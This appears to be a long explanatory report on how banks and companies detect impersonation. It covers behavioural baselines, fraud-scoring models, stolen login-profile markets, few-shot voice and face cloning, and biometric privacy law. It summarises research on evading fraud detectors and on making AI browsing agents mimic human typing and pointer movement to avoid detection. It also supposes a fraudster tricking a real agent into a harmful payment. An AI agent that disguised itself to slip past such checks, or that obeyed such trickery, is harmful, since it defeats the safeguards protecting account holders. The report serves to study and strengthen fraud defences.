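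Better measurement can't remove the false alarms that occur when honest employees act out of character. Suppose each of a company's 2,000 employees does something unusual once a month, and criminals take over two accounts a year. A detector that flagged every unusual act and nothing else would raise 24,000 alarms a year about honest employees, or 12,000 for each stolen account. It could still miss both takeovers if the criminals did only what the accounts' owners normally do.

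This may be one reason for the gap between research and practice that *ORTHRUS* (2025) describes. Researchers have reported near-perfect accuracy for recent graph detectors, but companies remain reluctant to adopt them. Accuracy on recorded attacks is a poor guide to how many alarms a security team would have to investigate on a normal day. Measurements from everyday use would be much more informative, but they seem to be scarce.

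A company can check alarms with less work by using a separate device to ask the account's owner to confirm unusual activity, as IdentityMailer does with unusual emails. This works less well for a program's account, because no owner can remember what the program was doing.

### When an AI agent does the typing

Behavioural baselines can also mislead when nobody is forging anything, because people have begun to use AI agents, programs that browse websites, write messages and buy things for them. If the director asks an agent to fill in a payment form, the request is genuine, but the typing and pointer movements aren't the director's.

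At 50 words a minute, a person presses a key about every quarter of a second. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that Atlas Agent, ChatGPT Agent, Claude and Comet could fill in a whole text field at once. Manus pressed keys tens of milliseconds apart, and Skyvern and Browser Use only a few milliseconds apart. Claude could also type key by key, with gaps of tenths of a millisecond. A typing detector would correctly reject any of these as the director's typing, even though the director had approved the payment.

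Websites can often recognise which agent product is being used. In controlled tests, *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) told six agents apart without error by their keyboard and mouse activity. One test page had a button that appeared only when the pointer moved over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Most agents relied on the keyboard more than the mouse, but Skyvern behaved more like a person.

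These signs may not last. *Whose Agent Are You?* found that ChatGPT's agent entered text one character at a time, while *FP-Agent* found that it filled fields directly. The difference might come from the task or the product version, and either would make a stored profile of the product less reliable. Developers can also make agents behave more like humans. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), researchers added increasingly elaborate imitations of human behaviour, including random pauses, curved pointer paths, small idle movements and time spent apparently reading the page.

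Even perfect recognition of the product wouldn't identify its user. If the director always uses Claude and a third of thieves do too, seeing Claude only triples the odds that the user is the director rather than a thief. This evidence weakens as one product becomes more popular. No published study seems to have tested whether software can tell one person's agent from another person's copy of the same agent.

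A bank could refuse to deal with AI agents, but that would shut out customers who have good reasons to use them. If it exempts agents from the typing test, a thief can avoid the test by using one. The bank could instead compare what the agent does with the customer's past choices, such as which suppliers it pays. These choices may still reflect the customer's habits if the customer makes them. But if the customer only tells the agent to "find a cheaper supplier", the agent will choose one that isn't in the baseline, even though the request is genuine.

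Agents could also identify themselves. In one possible scheme, the developer gives the agent a secret key for signing each request and publishes a matching key that websites use to check the signature. The signature would show which company runs the agent, but not whose instructions it is following. To show that, the director could use a key on their own phone to sign a permission, such as "this agent may pay our existing suppliers up to €5,000 until Friday". The bank would check both signatures and refuse any request outside the permission's limits.

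Like the key in a banking app, this protection doesn't depend on how well anyone can imitate the director. It would fail if a thief took over the phone, and it wouldn't stop a fraudster from tricking the real agent into making a harmful payment that the permission allows. A thief who got into the director's account with the agent's developer could also give the agent orders within the permission's limits. The developer might notice an unfamiliar typing rhythm, because it receives the director's own keystrokes even when the bank doesn't.

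## Payment fraud models and the trade in stolen customer profiles

A thief who has taken over an account still has to move the money. Each payment gives the bank another chance to notice the fraud, because the bank has a record of how the customer normally spends.

### How a bank scores a payment

A payment order contains little besides an amount, a time, the recipient's account and some details of the device and connection. The bank learns much more by comparing it with the customer's earlier payments. Suppose someone logged in as the director sends money from the director's personal account in the middle of the night:

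| In the payment order | Compared with the director's history |
|---|---|
| €2,500 | 12 times the director's average payment |
| 03:10 | The director has never paid anyone between midnight and 6 am |
| Recipient's account | The director has never paid this account |
| Internet connection | The director has never used this network |
| Nothing | This is the third payment in an hour |

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, tested detectors that use figures like these, calculated over the past hour, day, week and month. Most learned from examples of fraud against many customers how much weight to give each figure. One of these was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the recipient is new.

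Such a model is both a personal detector and a generic one. The director's history shows that €2,500 is unusually high for them, and other customers' cases show how often a jump like that turns out to be fraud.

An unfamiliar device or location may expose an impostor who makes a payment. But when a fraudster tricks the real customer into paying, as in the finance clerk's case, all the evidence of identity is genuine and only the spending can look suspicious.

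### What the history adds

Payment companies now train large models on customers' histories, much as AI developers train language models on text. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, describe one from the payments company Ant International. It combines the histories of the user, card and device with details of the payment and links between users. To see how much each type of data contributed, the researchers removed some of it and tested the model again. The table shows how much fraud the model caught when it flagged the riskiest 0.5% of payments:

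| Data used | Fraud caught |
|---|---|
| Everything | 10.1% |
| Everything except histories | 1.8% |
| Everything except links between users | 5.5% |
| Everything except payment details | 4.4% |
| Histories only | 4.3% |
| Payment details only | 0.3% |

The payment details were useless by themselves, since flagging 0.5% of payments at random would also catch about 0.5% of fraud. The results varied a lot between runs, but the loss from removing the histories is too large to be chance. The model also uses the device's history, though, so this loss doesn't isolate what a customer's own baseline adds. A phone already used with six other people's cards looks suspicious however the customer normally spends.

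From June to October 2026, Ant International tested the model on live card payments alongside two older ones. In the first eight weeks, the models only scored payments. The 0.5% of payments that the new model rated riskiest included 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 7.4% and 16.5% for the older models. Each model then decided which payments to stop. Chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a dispute, made up a 28% smaller share of spending under the new model than under the weaker of the older ones, or 26% smaller after an adjustment for dates. These are the company's own figures, but they come from a test in which real fraudsters were trying to get past the models. They don't show how much of the gain came from the histories, because the models differed in other ways too.

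*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model that Visa trained on about six billion payments by 30 million cardholders. The model reads up to 512 past payments per card, which covers more than two years for most people. Visa reports that the model detects abnormal behaviour 111% better than the system it was using, but keeps the measure secret, so it is hard to tell how many more frauds the model would catch.

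The model's first guess at the next payment had the right merchant 14% of the time, the right type of merchant 43% and the right country 56%. Spending is therefore partly predictable from history, which helps the bank but could also help a thief who has the same history. *TransactionGPT* (2025), also from Visa, describes a model that can generate a customer's likely future payments. None of these studies tested what a forger could do with such a model.

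### Thieves who study their victim

In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (2018), Carminati, Polino and colleagues built a tool that disguises frauds to avoid detection, and showed on data from a large Italian bank that such attacks can work. The 2020 study then varied what the thief knew.

For that study, Carminati and colleagues used two sets of payments from one bank, made in 2012–13 and 2014–15. Each set covered more than 50,000 customers and about half a million payments. The data contained no known frauds, so the researchers added simulated ones that bank experts had helped to design. A random forest caught 96% of the simulated frauds.

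The researchers then simulated smarter thieves, who had broken into a customer's online banking and could read at least a month of the customer's payments. Each thief used a separate fraud detector, trained on stolen banking data, to predict which payments would look normal for that customer, and sent only those. The thief could choose the amount and time, but the money always went to an account the customer had never paid. The table shows the share of these payments that passed as genuine, across three strategies with different amounts:

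| What the thief has | Random forest | Neural network | The bank's own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of the victim's payments, and old data on other customers | 60–63% | 85–89% | 75–95% |
| All the data used to train the detector | 57–59% | 87–89% | 75–94% |
| A month of the victim's payments, old data, and knowledge of how the detector summarises payments | 52–65% | 85–93% | Not tested |
| Complete knowledge of the detector and its data | 100% | 100% | 100% |

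Extra information helped the thieves little unless they knew everything about the detector. Several months of a victim's payments were no more useful than one month, so a small leak of a spending history may do almost as much damage as a large one. But every thief had at least one month of payments, so the experiment can't show how much that first month helped.

The last column is weak evidence that studying the victim helps, because the bank's own system caught only 11.5% of ordinary frauds. The random forest results are more informative, because that model missed about 4% of ordinary frauds but around 60% of those by a thief who could only guess at the detector from other data.

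A thief who keeps stealing from the same victim is still likely to be detected. When the least informed thief tried to steal €50,000 from each victim in payments of €2,500, the random forest flagged at least one payment for 93% of victims. When the thief made up to five payments of €15,000 instead, it flagged at least one for 68%. A bank that froze the account at the first alarm would limit the loss. A fully informed thief was less likely to be detected but did not always steal more. With the €15,000 strategy against the random forest, the fully informed thief took €7.7 million from 320 victims and the least informed took €8.1 million, because the fully informed thief held back many more payments.

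Every fraudulent payment went to a new account, but the random forest still missed most of them, even though its inputs included whether the account was new. Ordinary customers pay new accounts fairly often, so a new payee is probably a weaker sign of fraud for a personal account than for a company that has used the same suppliers for years.

False alarms are also a bigger problem than the study suggests. The random forest flagged 1% of all payments, and 71% of its alerts were correct, but only because the researchers had made fraud unusually common. If one payment in 10,000 were fraudulent, the same detector would raise about 30 false alarms for each ordinary fraud caught.

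### A past that the thief can't change

In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) simulate a thief who has plenty of stolen cards but no customer histories. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different payments and adjusts its choices based on which ones succeed.

In one test on artificial card payments, the program could set every figure the detector used, including summaries of past payments, which no real thief could do. Across 4,000 attempts, 75% of its payments got past the detector, a random forest. When the program could set only the details of the payment itself, 28% got past.

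The success rate was also 28% when the program could see customers' histories but not change them, so the histories protected customers because they were fixed, and keeping them secret added nothing. This may be partly because the researchers used software that generated customers' histories separately from those of the payment terminals. On real card data, where the researchers chose at random which figures the program could see or change, seeing more of the fixed figures helped the program slightly, raising its success rate from 64% to 69% in one comparison.

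The choice of detector mattered far more. In the test where 28% of payments got past the random forest, 97% got past a neural network, although the two caught ordinary fraud almost equally well. Carminati and colleagues also found random forests harder to fool than neural networks.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, provide more evidence that a detector's safety depends on what an attacker can change. On a set of online card payments, their attack produced an average of 94 valid altered records that fooled a neural network. When they stopped the attack from changing fields that a real attacker couldn't control, such as a company's internal risk scores, the average fell to 4.

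The same restriction didn't help on loan data, where the number of successful records rose from 2,071 to 2,832, partly because more of the altered records were valid. Borrowers choose the loan amount and report their own income, and the model relied heavily on fields like these. A bank therefore gains most from a customer's history if its model relies on the parts a thief can't change.

A patient thief can still add to the account's history. Han and colleagues describe "account nurturing", in which fraudsters build up routine-looking activity before they misuse an account. If a thief uses the director's account to send €20 a month to a supposed gardener and nobody notices, the gardener soon stops being a new payee. The large payment that follows will still be unusual in size, but it will no longer go to a new payee, which would have been one of the bank's best warnings.

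### Stolen profiles for sale

A thief can buy a victim's data instead of collecting it. Many websites use risk-based authentication, which compares each login with the customer's earlier ones and asks for further proof only if something looks unusual. Campobasso and Allodi (2020), in *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, describe a criminal market that sold what a thief needs to pass this check. *Understanding and Characterizing the Cybercriminal Ecosystem Enabling Attack Innovation at Scale* (2024) identifies it as Genesis Market, which was invitation-only.

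Malware on victims' computers collected their passwords, cookies and device fingerprints. A cookie is a small piece of data that can keep a browser logged in, so a thief who copies one may never see the login page. A device fingerprint describes the browser and computer, including the screen size and language. Some stolen profiles also included behavioural fingerprints. The buyer loaded the profile into a browser and looked to the website like the returning customer.

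The buyer replays a stolen profile, so they need no generative AI or skill at forgery. Genesis had about 262,000 profiles on sale in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Russian IMPaaS industrializes high-stakes cybercrime*. In *Know Your Cybercriminal*, Campobasso and Allodi (2023) later observed a leading Russian market of this kind for 161 days. They estimated that it sold up to about 700 profiles a day for a total of about $4,000, or less than $6 each.

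Police from several countries seized Genesis Market's websites in April 2023. The seizure stopped sales on those sites but couldn't make the profiles private again, because buyers already had copies.

In the authentication game, a breach turns the defender's *k* baseline samples into the attacker's *m* leaked ones. This is worse than an ordinary leak of the same size, where the forger's samples are different from the authenticator's. A thief who steals the baseline knows everything the authenticator knows about the person. The best forger can work out which new samples the authenticator would expect and pick among them at random, as if the real person had produced them. Accuracy then falls to 50%, however small the baseline was. In the earlier voice example, accuracy would drop from 84.5% to 50% if the forger's 10 recordings were the same as the authenticator's.

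The authenticator can recover by collecting new recordings that the thief hasn't seen. Ten such recordings would bring accuracy back to 84.5%.

Banks can cancel stolen passwords and cookies at once and ask the customer to register a clean device. But they can't cancel a spending history, which online banking shows to anyone who logs in. Even the more active customers in Carminati and colleagues' data typically made only 11 payments a month, so a new private history would take months to build.

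A thief who has read a customer's whole account still can't see other customers' payments or how the bank's model works, and may not see which devices and networks the customer used in the past. The bank may therefore keep part of its advantage if its model makes good use of what the thief can't see.

### When the real customer makes the payment

The clerk logs in as usual and approves the transfer on the right phone. The password, secret key and typing rhythm all correctly identify the clerk, because nobody is impersonating the customer to the bank.

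A spending baseline may still help. If the company has paid the same forty suppliers for years, an urgent €200,000 transfer to a new account abroad stands out. But a genuine payment for a new machine could look the same. And if the bank asks the clerk to confirm the transfer, the clerk will probably say yes, because they have just heard what sounded like the director's voice.

The receiving account may provide better evidence. It might have opened last week, taken in large sums from strangers and passed them on within minutes. The company's bank can't see any of this if the account is at another bank. Even a huge model can miss connections between accounts. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, a model from the banking company Revolut that learned from data covering 24 billion events and 26 million users. Han and colleagues note that PRAGMA's developers found such patterns hard to detect because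 the model read each customer's history separately.

In Project Hertha, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, an organisation of central banks) and the Bank of England tested how much a wider view would add. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* (2025) reports the results. The researchers used AI to generate a year of artificial data, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions, then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types.

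Each bank could see everything about its own customers. The payment system could see transfers between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded identities of the sender and recipient. Everyone flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts:

| Type of scheme | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
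| Not in the training data | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

With the payment system's help, the banks found 12% more illicit accounts overall and 26% more in the unfamiliar types of scheme. The payment system did almost as well as the banks with far less data on each customer, so broad data can make up for much of the missing detail. But because about 1% of accounts were illicit, roughly half of the accounts the combined system flagged belonged to innocent people.

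An earlier project, Aurora, found that pooling data could triple detection accuracy, but it compared pooling with simple rules applied by separate banks. Hertha's smaller gain is probably a better guide for banks that already use modern models.

With the payment system's data, models that looked for unusual accounts without any examples of past crime found only 6% of illicit accounts, and at least 92% of their alerts were wrong. Models trained on known cases found 39% of illicit accounts. The best way to use pooled data therefore depends on banks reporting which alerts were correct.

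Hertha may not be a good guide to how much pooled data would help the clerk. Its simulated criminals followed patterns that experts had designed, and real ones may be more varied or change tactics once banks start pooling data. The project modelled money laundering, which often follows fraud, rather than fraud itself, and it left out business accounts. It also flagged accounts rather than individual payments, and an account may not look suspicious until several victims have sent it money, which is too late to protect the first.

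For later victims, pooled data could make the bank's warning more convincing. The BIS Innovation Hub suggests that the payment system explain why it flagged an account, mainly to help banks investigate, but the bank could pass some of that explanation on. The clerk can easily dismiss a warning that a payment is "unusual", because the director has just explained why it is urgent. The clerk would find it much harder to dismiss a warning that the supposed supplier's account opened last week and has already forwarded money from twelve other companies.

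## What changes when a few examples are enough

In the bank tests, one month of a victim's payments was as useful to a thief as several months. Forgers can also imitate voices, faces and writing from much less material than they once needed. That weakens the case for guarding a large archive, but some secrets in it may still be worth protecting.

### How much material a forger needs

In 2016, Google DeepMind used about 25 hours of recordings to train WaveNet, an early neural speech generator, to reproduce one professional speaker's English voice. The attackers in the 2019 ASVspoof contest had 200 utterances from each target. By 2023, Microsoft's VALL-E could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to work from clips of 1.2 to 4 seconds.

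Beyond a few seconds, extra speech may add little. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners gave clones an average similarity rating of 3.87 when the system had two seconds of speech, 3.94 with four, 4.02 with six and 4.03 with eight. Each rating is uncertain by about 0.1, so even the gain from two seconds to eight is small.

These clones may fool a stranger but not someone who knows the voice. Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* that recent systems match or beat real recordings on standard similarity scores. They also cite a study in which people distinguished recordings of their own voice from clones with 87% accuracy, mainly by accent, rhythm and melody.

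Faking video of a person also came to require less footage of them. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington needed many hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses to match his mouth to new audio. *Proxy Avatar Meets Low-Rank Caching* (2026) contrasts such person-specific methods with newer ones that are trained on many people and can animate faces that weren't in their training data. SadTalker, from 2023, needs only one image of the person.

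Some developers are again asking for more than a single photo, which shows one angle and one expression but not how the person moves while talking. *Avatar V* (2026), from the video company HeyGen, describes a generator that takes from a few seconds to several minutes of video, and at least ten seconds of speech for the voice.

A few samples improve an AI's imitation of someone's writing, but the imitation is still less recognizable as theirs than their real writing. Wang and colleagues trained software to guess which of 150 Enron employees had written an email. When GPT-4o imitated an employee without seeing any samples, that employee was among the software's top five guesses 29% of the time. With five samples the figure was 60%, compared with 80% for real emails. For blogs, where the software chose among 100 authors, five samples raised the figure from 17% to 39%, compared with 95% for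 real posts. More samples don't seem to close these gaps, at least when the forger only prompts the model. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested prompts with up to 20 excerpts and found that imitations were best with five. But when a model was trained on someone's messages, the chat imitations kept improving well beyond 500 examples.

The variety of the samples matters too. When Wang and colleagues chose five samples on the same topic as the email to be forged, verifiers accepted 81% of the Enron imitations instead of 95%. The researchers suspect that samples on one topic show less of the author's range. A forger with five of the director's emails about a single deal may therefore be worse off than one with five emails about different subjects.

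### Why a few examples can be enough

The forger's model has already learned from many other people. *PilotTTS* (2026) describes a voice cloner trained on about 200,000 hours of speech and calls this substantially less than several competitors use. HeyGen's training data includes more than 100 million clips, with links between clips of the same person in different scenes. A model can use these linked clips to learn which features stay with a person and which come from the lighting or the room. A new person's samples then only have to show how that person differs from others.

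A single measurement, such as the pitch of a voice, shows how this works. Suppose one person's recordings vary around that person's true average with variance 1, and people's true averages vary around a population average μ with variance τ². A forger has *m* recordings of the director, with an average of *y*. If everything follows a bell curve, the best estimate of the director's true average is

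*w·y* + (1 − *w*)·μ, where *w* = *m*τ² / (1 + *m*τ²).

The formula weighs two imperfect guesses. The recordings' average *y* misses the truth with variance 1/*m*, and the population average misses it with variance τ². The more reliable guess gets more weight. Averaged over many people, the squared error of the combined estimate is

1 / (*m* + 1/τ²).

Without population knowledge it would be 1/*m*, so knowing the population is worth 1/τ² extra recordings. The table compares a trait on which people differ a lot (τ² = 4) with one on which they differ little (τ² = 0.25):

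| Recordings | Weight on them, τ² = 4 | Squared error, τ² = 4 | Weight on them, τ² = 0.25 | Squared error, τ² = 0.25 | Squared error without population knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.25 | No estimate |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Population knowledge helps an impersonator only as much as a quarter of a recording if people differ a lot, but as much as four recordings if they differ little. In the authentication game, a voice test of 20 samples with 100 measurements was 99.3% accurate against an impersonator with 10 leaked samples when the authenticator had an unlimited baseline. Population knowledge equivalent to four extra samples would reduce that accuracy to about 90% if the authenticator checks only how far the voice is from the baseline.

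The bigger benefit probably comes from traits that go together. Someone with Scottish vowels is likely to have a Scottish "r" as well, so a forger who has heard only the vowels can make a good guess. Suppose the forger knows one trait exactly and has never observed a second. If the correlation between them across people is *c*, the forger's uncertainty about the second trait falls from τ² to

τ²(1 − *c*²).

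When two traits have a correlation of 0.9, knowing one for a given person removes 81% of the uncertainty about the other, even without a sample of it. Knowing one doesn't help predict the other if the traits are uncorrelated, however many other people the model has learned from.

The estimate also pulls an imitation towards the average person. Suppose τ² = 4 and the director's true average is 4 above μ. A forger with one recording will aim 0.8 too low on average, and a forger with ten will aim 0.1 too low. A gap of 0.8 wouldn't stand out in one sample, because the director's own recordings vary by about 1. But a defender who knows the director well could check whether many traits have shifted towards the average at once. Mikheev and colleagues noticed something similar in several competing voice cloners, which tended to produce a clean, studio-like voice further from the real speaker.

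This example is not the best possible attack. A forger could avoid the pull by copying the leaked average exactly, but the error would be larger for most people.

### Are unusual people harder to fake?

If forgers rely on the population average, unusual people should be harder to imitate. In the τ² = 4 example with one recording, the expected squared error is 0.64 for someone exactly at the average and 1.28 for the director, who is two spreads away. With ten recordings, the director's error is only 10% larger than the average person's. An unusual voice or style should therefore help most when very little has leaked.

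The evidence from writing doesn't support the prediction. Gupta and Ishihara found that distinctive reviewers were no harder to imitate, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.15 depending on the model and the measure. This may be because they measured how far a reviewer's style was from the most similar other reviewers, not from the average, and two people can write very oddly in much the same way. They had also chosen unusually consistent writers, whose samples are especially informative, so the pull should have been weak.

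It is more likely that each model drifted towards a style of its own. Software that looked only at words and word pairs could tell the six models and the human reviewers apart with 87% accuracy, and the word "Compared" was the best clue to Grok. Zeng and Nini likewise found that GPT-4o's wording was more varied than that of the people it imitated. If so, how closely an imitation matches a director depends on how far the director's style is from the model's, and an eccentric writer's style may be no further from it than a typical writer's.

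A voice-cloning study gives the prediction some support. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cloned 20 Mandarin speakers with heavy regional accents and 20 with standard accents, using about 20 seconds of speech from each. With two of the three cloning systems, 67 listeners found that the accented speakers' clones resembled the originals less than the standard speakers' clones did. Clones were also easier to understand than the real speech, especially when the speaker had a regional accent, as would be expected if cloning pulled voices towards the standard accent. However, the two groups' recordings came from different collections, so accent may not be the only cause of these differences.

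Software largely failed to detect this difference. The encoder ECAPA-TDNN placed accented speakers' clones further from the originals than other speakers' clones, at an average distance of 0.491 compared with 0.416. But each accented speaker's real recordings also differed more from one another. After Yang and colleagues subtracted that normal variation, the distances were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.074 and 0.079. A personal detector that uses this encoder and allows for each person's variation might therefore gain nothing from the director's accent, even if the clerk can hear that the voice sounds wrong.

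Zhong and colleagues found a similar mismatch when people from Scotland and Australia judged clones of speakers from their own region. ECAPA-TDNN's similarity scores correlated at −0.11 with the listeners' ratings of how alike the speakers sounded. A colleague from the same town might therefore be better than a standard voiceprint at detecting a clone of someone with a local accent.

Other kinds of unusual voice don't show a consistent pattern. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) used three encoders to compare clones of queer and transgender speakers with clones of other speakers. One cloning system did worse on the queer and transgender voices by all three encoders, another did better by all three, and several gave conflicting results. In *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), clones of several people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech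 slurred, stayed close to the one genuine recording of each person. Clones of one speaker who seemed more variable were sometimes less close to that speaker's recording. This fits Gupta and Ishihara's finding that consistency makes a person easier to imitate, whether or not the person is unusual.

Any protection that comes from having an unusual voice may also be temporary. *VoiceTTA* (2026) presents a method for adapting a voice-cloning system to each new speaker, and tests it on accented, slurred and children's speech because existing training data contains too little of these kinds of speech.

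### Defenders need fewer examples too

Defenders benefit from the same kind of learning. LUAR was trained on Reddit posts and reached its AUC of 96% on Amazon reviewers absent from its training data, with a single review as the baseline. Five other encoders that Gupta and Ishihara tried scored between 87.6% and 95.5%, so a better encoder can make up for some missing samples. Sawant's blog experiment showed that shorter texts need a larger baseline.

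For faces, Lin and colleagues also ran a separate test of VIPGuard with only one genuine photo of each person instead of 20 to 30. Four face-swapping programs appeared in both experiments:

| Face-swapping program | AUC with one photo | AUC with 20–30 photos |
|---|---|---|
| InSwap | 71.0% | 96.4% |
| BlendFace | 81.9% | 99.5% |
| SimSwap | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| UniFace | 86.7% | 99.7% |

One photo was clearly useful, but the extra photos may not explain the whole difference. The two experiments used different people and images, and the one-photo version skipped the final stage of training, in which VIPGuard learns a particular person's face. CUPID gained 7 to 11 points when it used ten reference videos instead of one. That is cleaner evidence that extra references help, because only the number of videos changed.

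Few-shot learning helps most when a side has little data. If knowing the population is worth four samples, a forger with one leaked recording gains the equivalent of four more, while a company with a thousand recordings gains almost nothing. A large archive therefore gives the company less of an advantage than it used to. The company gains most with people it hardly knows, such as a supplier's new accountant who has phoned only once. It can start checking that person's identity on the second call, but it should expect many mistakes with so little to compare.

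### Skill and missing information

An imitation can fail because the forger's model uses the samples poorly or because the samples lack information it needs. Better training can fix the first problem. But if the model can't infer a trait from the samples or from data on other people, only another leak will reveal it.

If a forger's only photo of the director shows a closed mouth, the generator has to fill in the teeth. A better generator will produce more convincing teeth, but they still won't be the director's. A detector with footage of the director laughing could detect the difference, and so could the clerk.

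HeyGen's results suggest that skill is improving quickly. Avatar V's videos had an average ArcFace similarity of 0.840 to the real person, close to the 0.861 for genuine videos and well above Veo 3.1's 0.714. But when three trained annotators compared 18 of Avatar V's videos with the real ones, they picked the real one 77.8% of the time. Avatar V also scored higher than genuine footage on lip sync, 8.97 against 7.93, so a defender might be able to treat unusually close lip sync as a sign of a fake. HeyGen ran these tests itself, and they don't show how much of the remaining gap a longer reference video would close.

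To separate the two limits, an experiment has to vary the samples and the generator independently. If a new generator does better with the same ten seconds of video, the old one wasn't making full use of the video. If the same generator does better with ten minutes, the shorter video left out information it could use. When more samples make no difference, as with prompted writing, the extra samples may still contain information about the target that the model can't use. No published study seems to have run the full experiment against a personal detector.

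More skill can even make a forger copy the wrong things. Mikheev and colleagues report that their system reproduces the acoustic quirks of the clip it receives. If the director had a cold that day, the clone may have one too. A company with recordings from twenty different days can tell which features are permanent, which is impossible from one clip.

Much of the useful information about a voice is easy to get, because a voicemail greeting may already contain several seconds of speech. A company can't expect to keep the sound of the director's voice secret, so it should look for traits that differ a lot between people, stay fairly stable in one person and have little connection with anything public. How the director pronounces "invoice" is a bad choice, because a forger can probably work it out from the greeting. How the director reacts when the clerk questions a payment may be a better one,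 provided nobody else has recorded those calls.

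## What collecting baselines costs in privacy

Private recordings can protect people only if someone collects them, and most of the people recorded will never be impersonated. In January 2017 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began asking callers to some of its helplines to repeat a set phrase that would serve as their password. By October 2018 the service, called Voice ID, had collected voice records from about 7 million people.

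The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained about HMRC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. According to the ICO's *Using biometric data in a fair, transparent and accountable manner* (2019), HMRC didn't give callers a clear way to decline or tell them that declining wouldn't harm them. HMRC also launched the service without properly assessing the privacy risks. The ICO concluded that HMRC had given "little or no consideration to the data protection principles". HMRC didn't publish a privacy notice until July 2018 and changed the recorded message that October, according to ICAS's *HMRC's worrying GDPR breach*.

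The law firm Birketts notes that the regulator was also concerned about the imbalance of power between HMRC and its callers, particularly those who relied on it for benefits. People who dislike a tax authority's voice login can't switch to a different authority the way they could switch banks.

HMRC then tried to get consent for the voiceprints it already had. Only about 1.25 million people replied, and about 20% of them refused, according to DWF's *The ICO takes Enforcement Action against HMRC* (2019). HMRC kept the records of everyone who hadn't replied and of some who had refused. In May 2019 the ICO ordered it to delete all voice data held without explicit consent, and to make its suppliers do the same.

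In *HMRC's Voice ID system and GDPR*, HMRC's chief executive, Thompson (2019), wrote that HMRC would delete about 5 million enrolments and keep about 1.5 million. HMRC kept the service running because, Thompson argued, it was popular, more secure and faster for callers. But it had valid consent from fewer than a quarter of the people it had enrolled.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Calls Out HMRC for Illegal Biometric Data Collection* reports that the ICO decided against fining HMRC because it thought the breach unlikely to cause anyone "damage or distress". It made that decision before a few seconds of speech were enough to clone a voice. Today a voiceprint protects its owner less, and a leak of the recordings used to create it could do more harm.

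### Which baselines count as biometric data

The outcome of the case depended on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also applied in the UK at the time. It defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics that makes it possible to identify them. A voiceprint calculated from a recorded phone call is therefore biometric data, though the recording itself is not necessarily. Stricter rules apply when an organisation uses biometric data to identify someone.

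The best-known American law on the subject is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, face or hand, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The two laws treat some baselines differently:

| Baseline | GDPR | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Voiceprint or face template | Biometric | Biometric |
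| Typing rhythm | Probably biometric if used to identify someone | Not on the list |
| Writing-style profile | Unclear | The law excludes writing samples |
| Payment history | Ordinary personal data | Not on the list |

Ordinary personal data still has legal protection in Europe, so a company can't do whatever it likes with three years of the director's email.

### Consent, and whether preventing fraud is an excuse

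Under the GDPR, a company can often use ordinary personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the use is necessary, and people's rights don't outweigh that interest. Fraud prevention counts as such an interest, so a bank can usually check payments against a customer's history without asking.

That isn't enough for biometric identification, which needs a further justification from a short list. The list includes explicit consent but not fraud prevention, although national laws can add exceptions for a substantial public interest. In HMRC's case, the ICO decided that only consent could have applied, even though the service was a security measure. Employers may struggle to rely on consent, because employees who fear for their jobs can't freely refuse.

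In Illinois, a company must give written notice and get a signed release before collecting biometric data. The law has no general exception for fraud prevention, but it exempts financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law. The finance clerk's bank might therefore be free to keep voiceprints without the notice and release that the clerk's employer would need to avoid a lawsuit.

The possible damages have recently fallen. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery instead of one for every scan, and on 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court applied that limit to cases already pending. The maximum is now $1,000 per person for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a wilful one, according to Reed Smith's *Seventh Circuit confirms retroactive application of BIPA's 2024 amendment*. A company that negligently broke the law by scanning the faces of 2,000 employees twice a day for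 250 days could previously have owed $1 billion, at $1,000 for each of a million scans. It now faces at most $2 million. Illinois courts could still interpret the amendment differently.

The European Commission has proposed a new exception to the GDPR's rules on biometrics. It would allow verification without consent where "the biometric data or the means needed for the verification" are under the person's sole control (quoted in Tsuiman, 2025, *Changes to GDPR Article 9*). A face template that never leaves the director's phone would probably qualify, but HMRC's central collection of voiceprints would not.

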